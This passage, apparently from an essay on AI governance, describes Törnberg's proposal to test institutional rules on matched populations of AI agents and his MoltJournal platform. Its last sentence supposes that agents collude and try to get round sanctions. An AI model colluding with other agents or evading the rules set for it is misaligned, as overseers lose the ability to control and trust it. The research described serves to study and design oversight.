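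Researchers can test some designs before a government adopts them. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes giving matched populations of AI agents different rules and comparing the results, much as the pricing experiments did. He has also built MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents, where outsiders can observe the rules at work and change them. Such experiments could show which sanctions stop agents from colluding and how the agents try to get round them, but they can't show whether legislators would impose those sanctions on companies that fund their campaigns.
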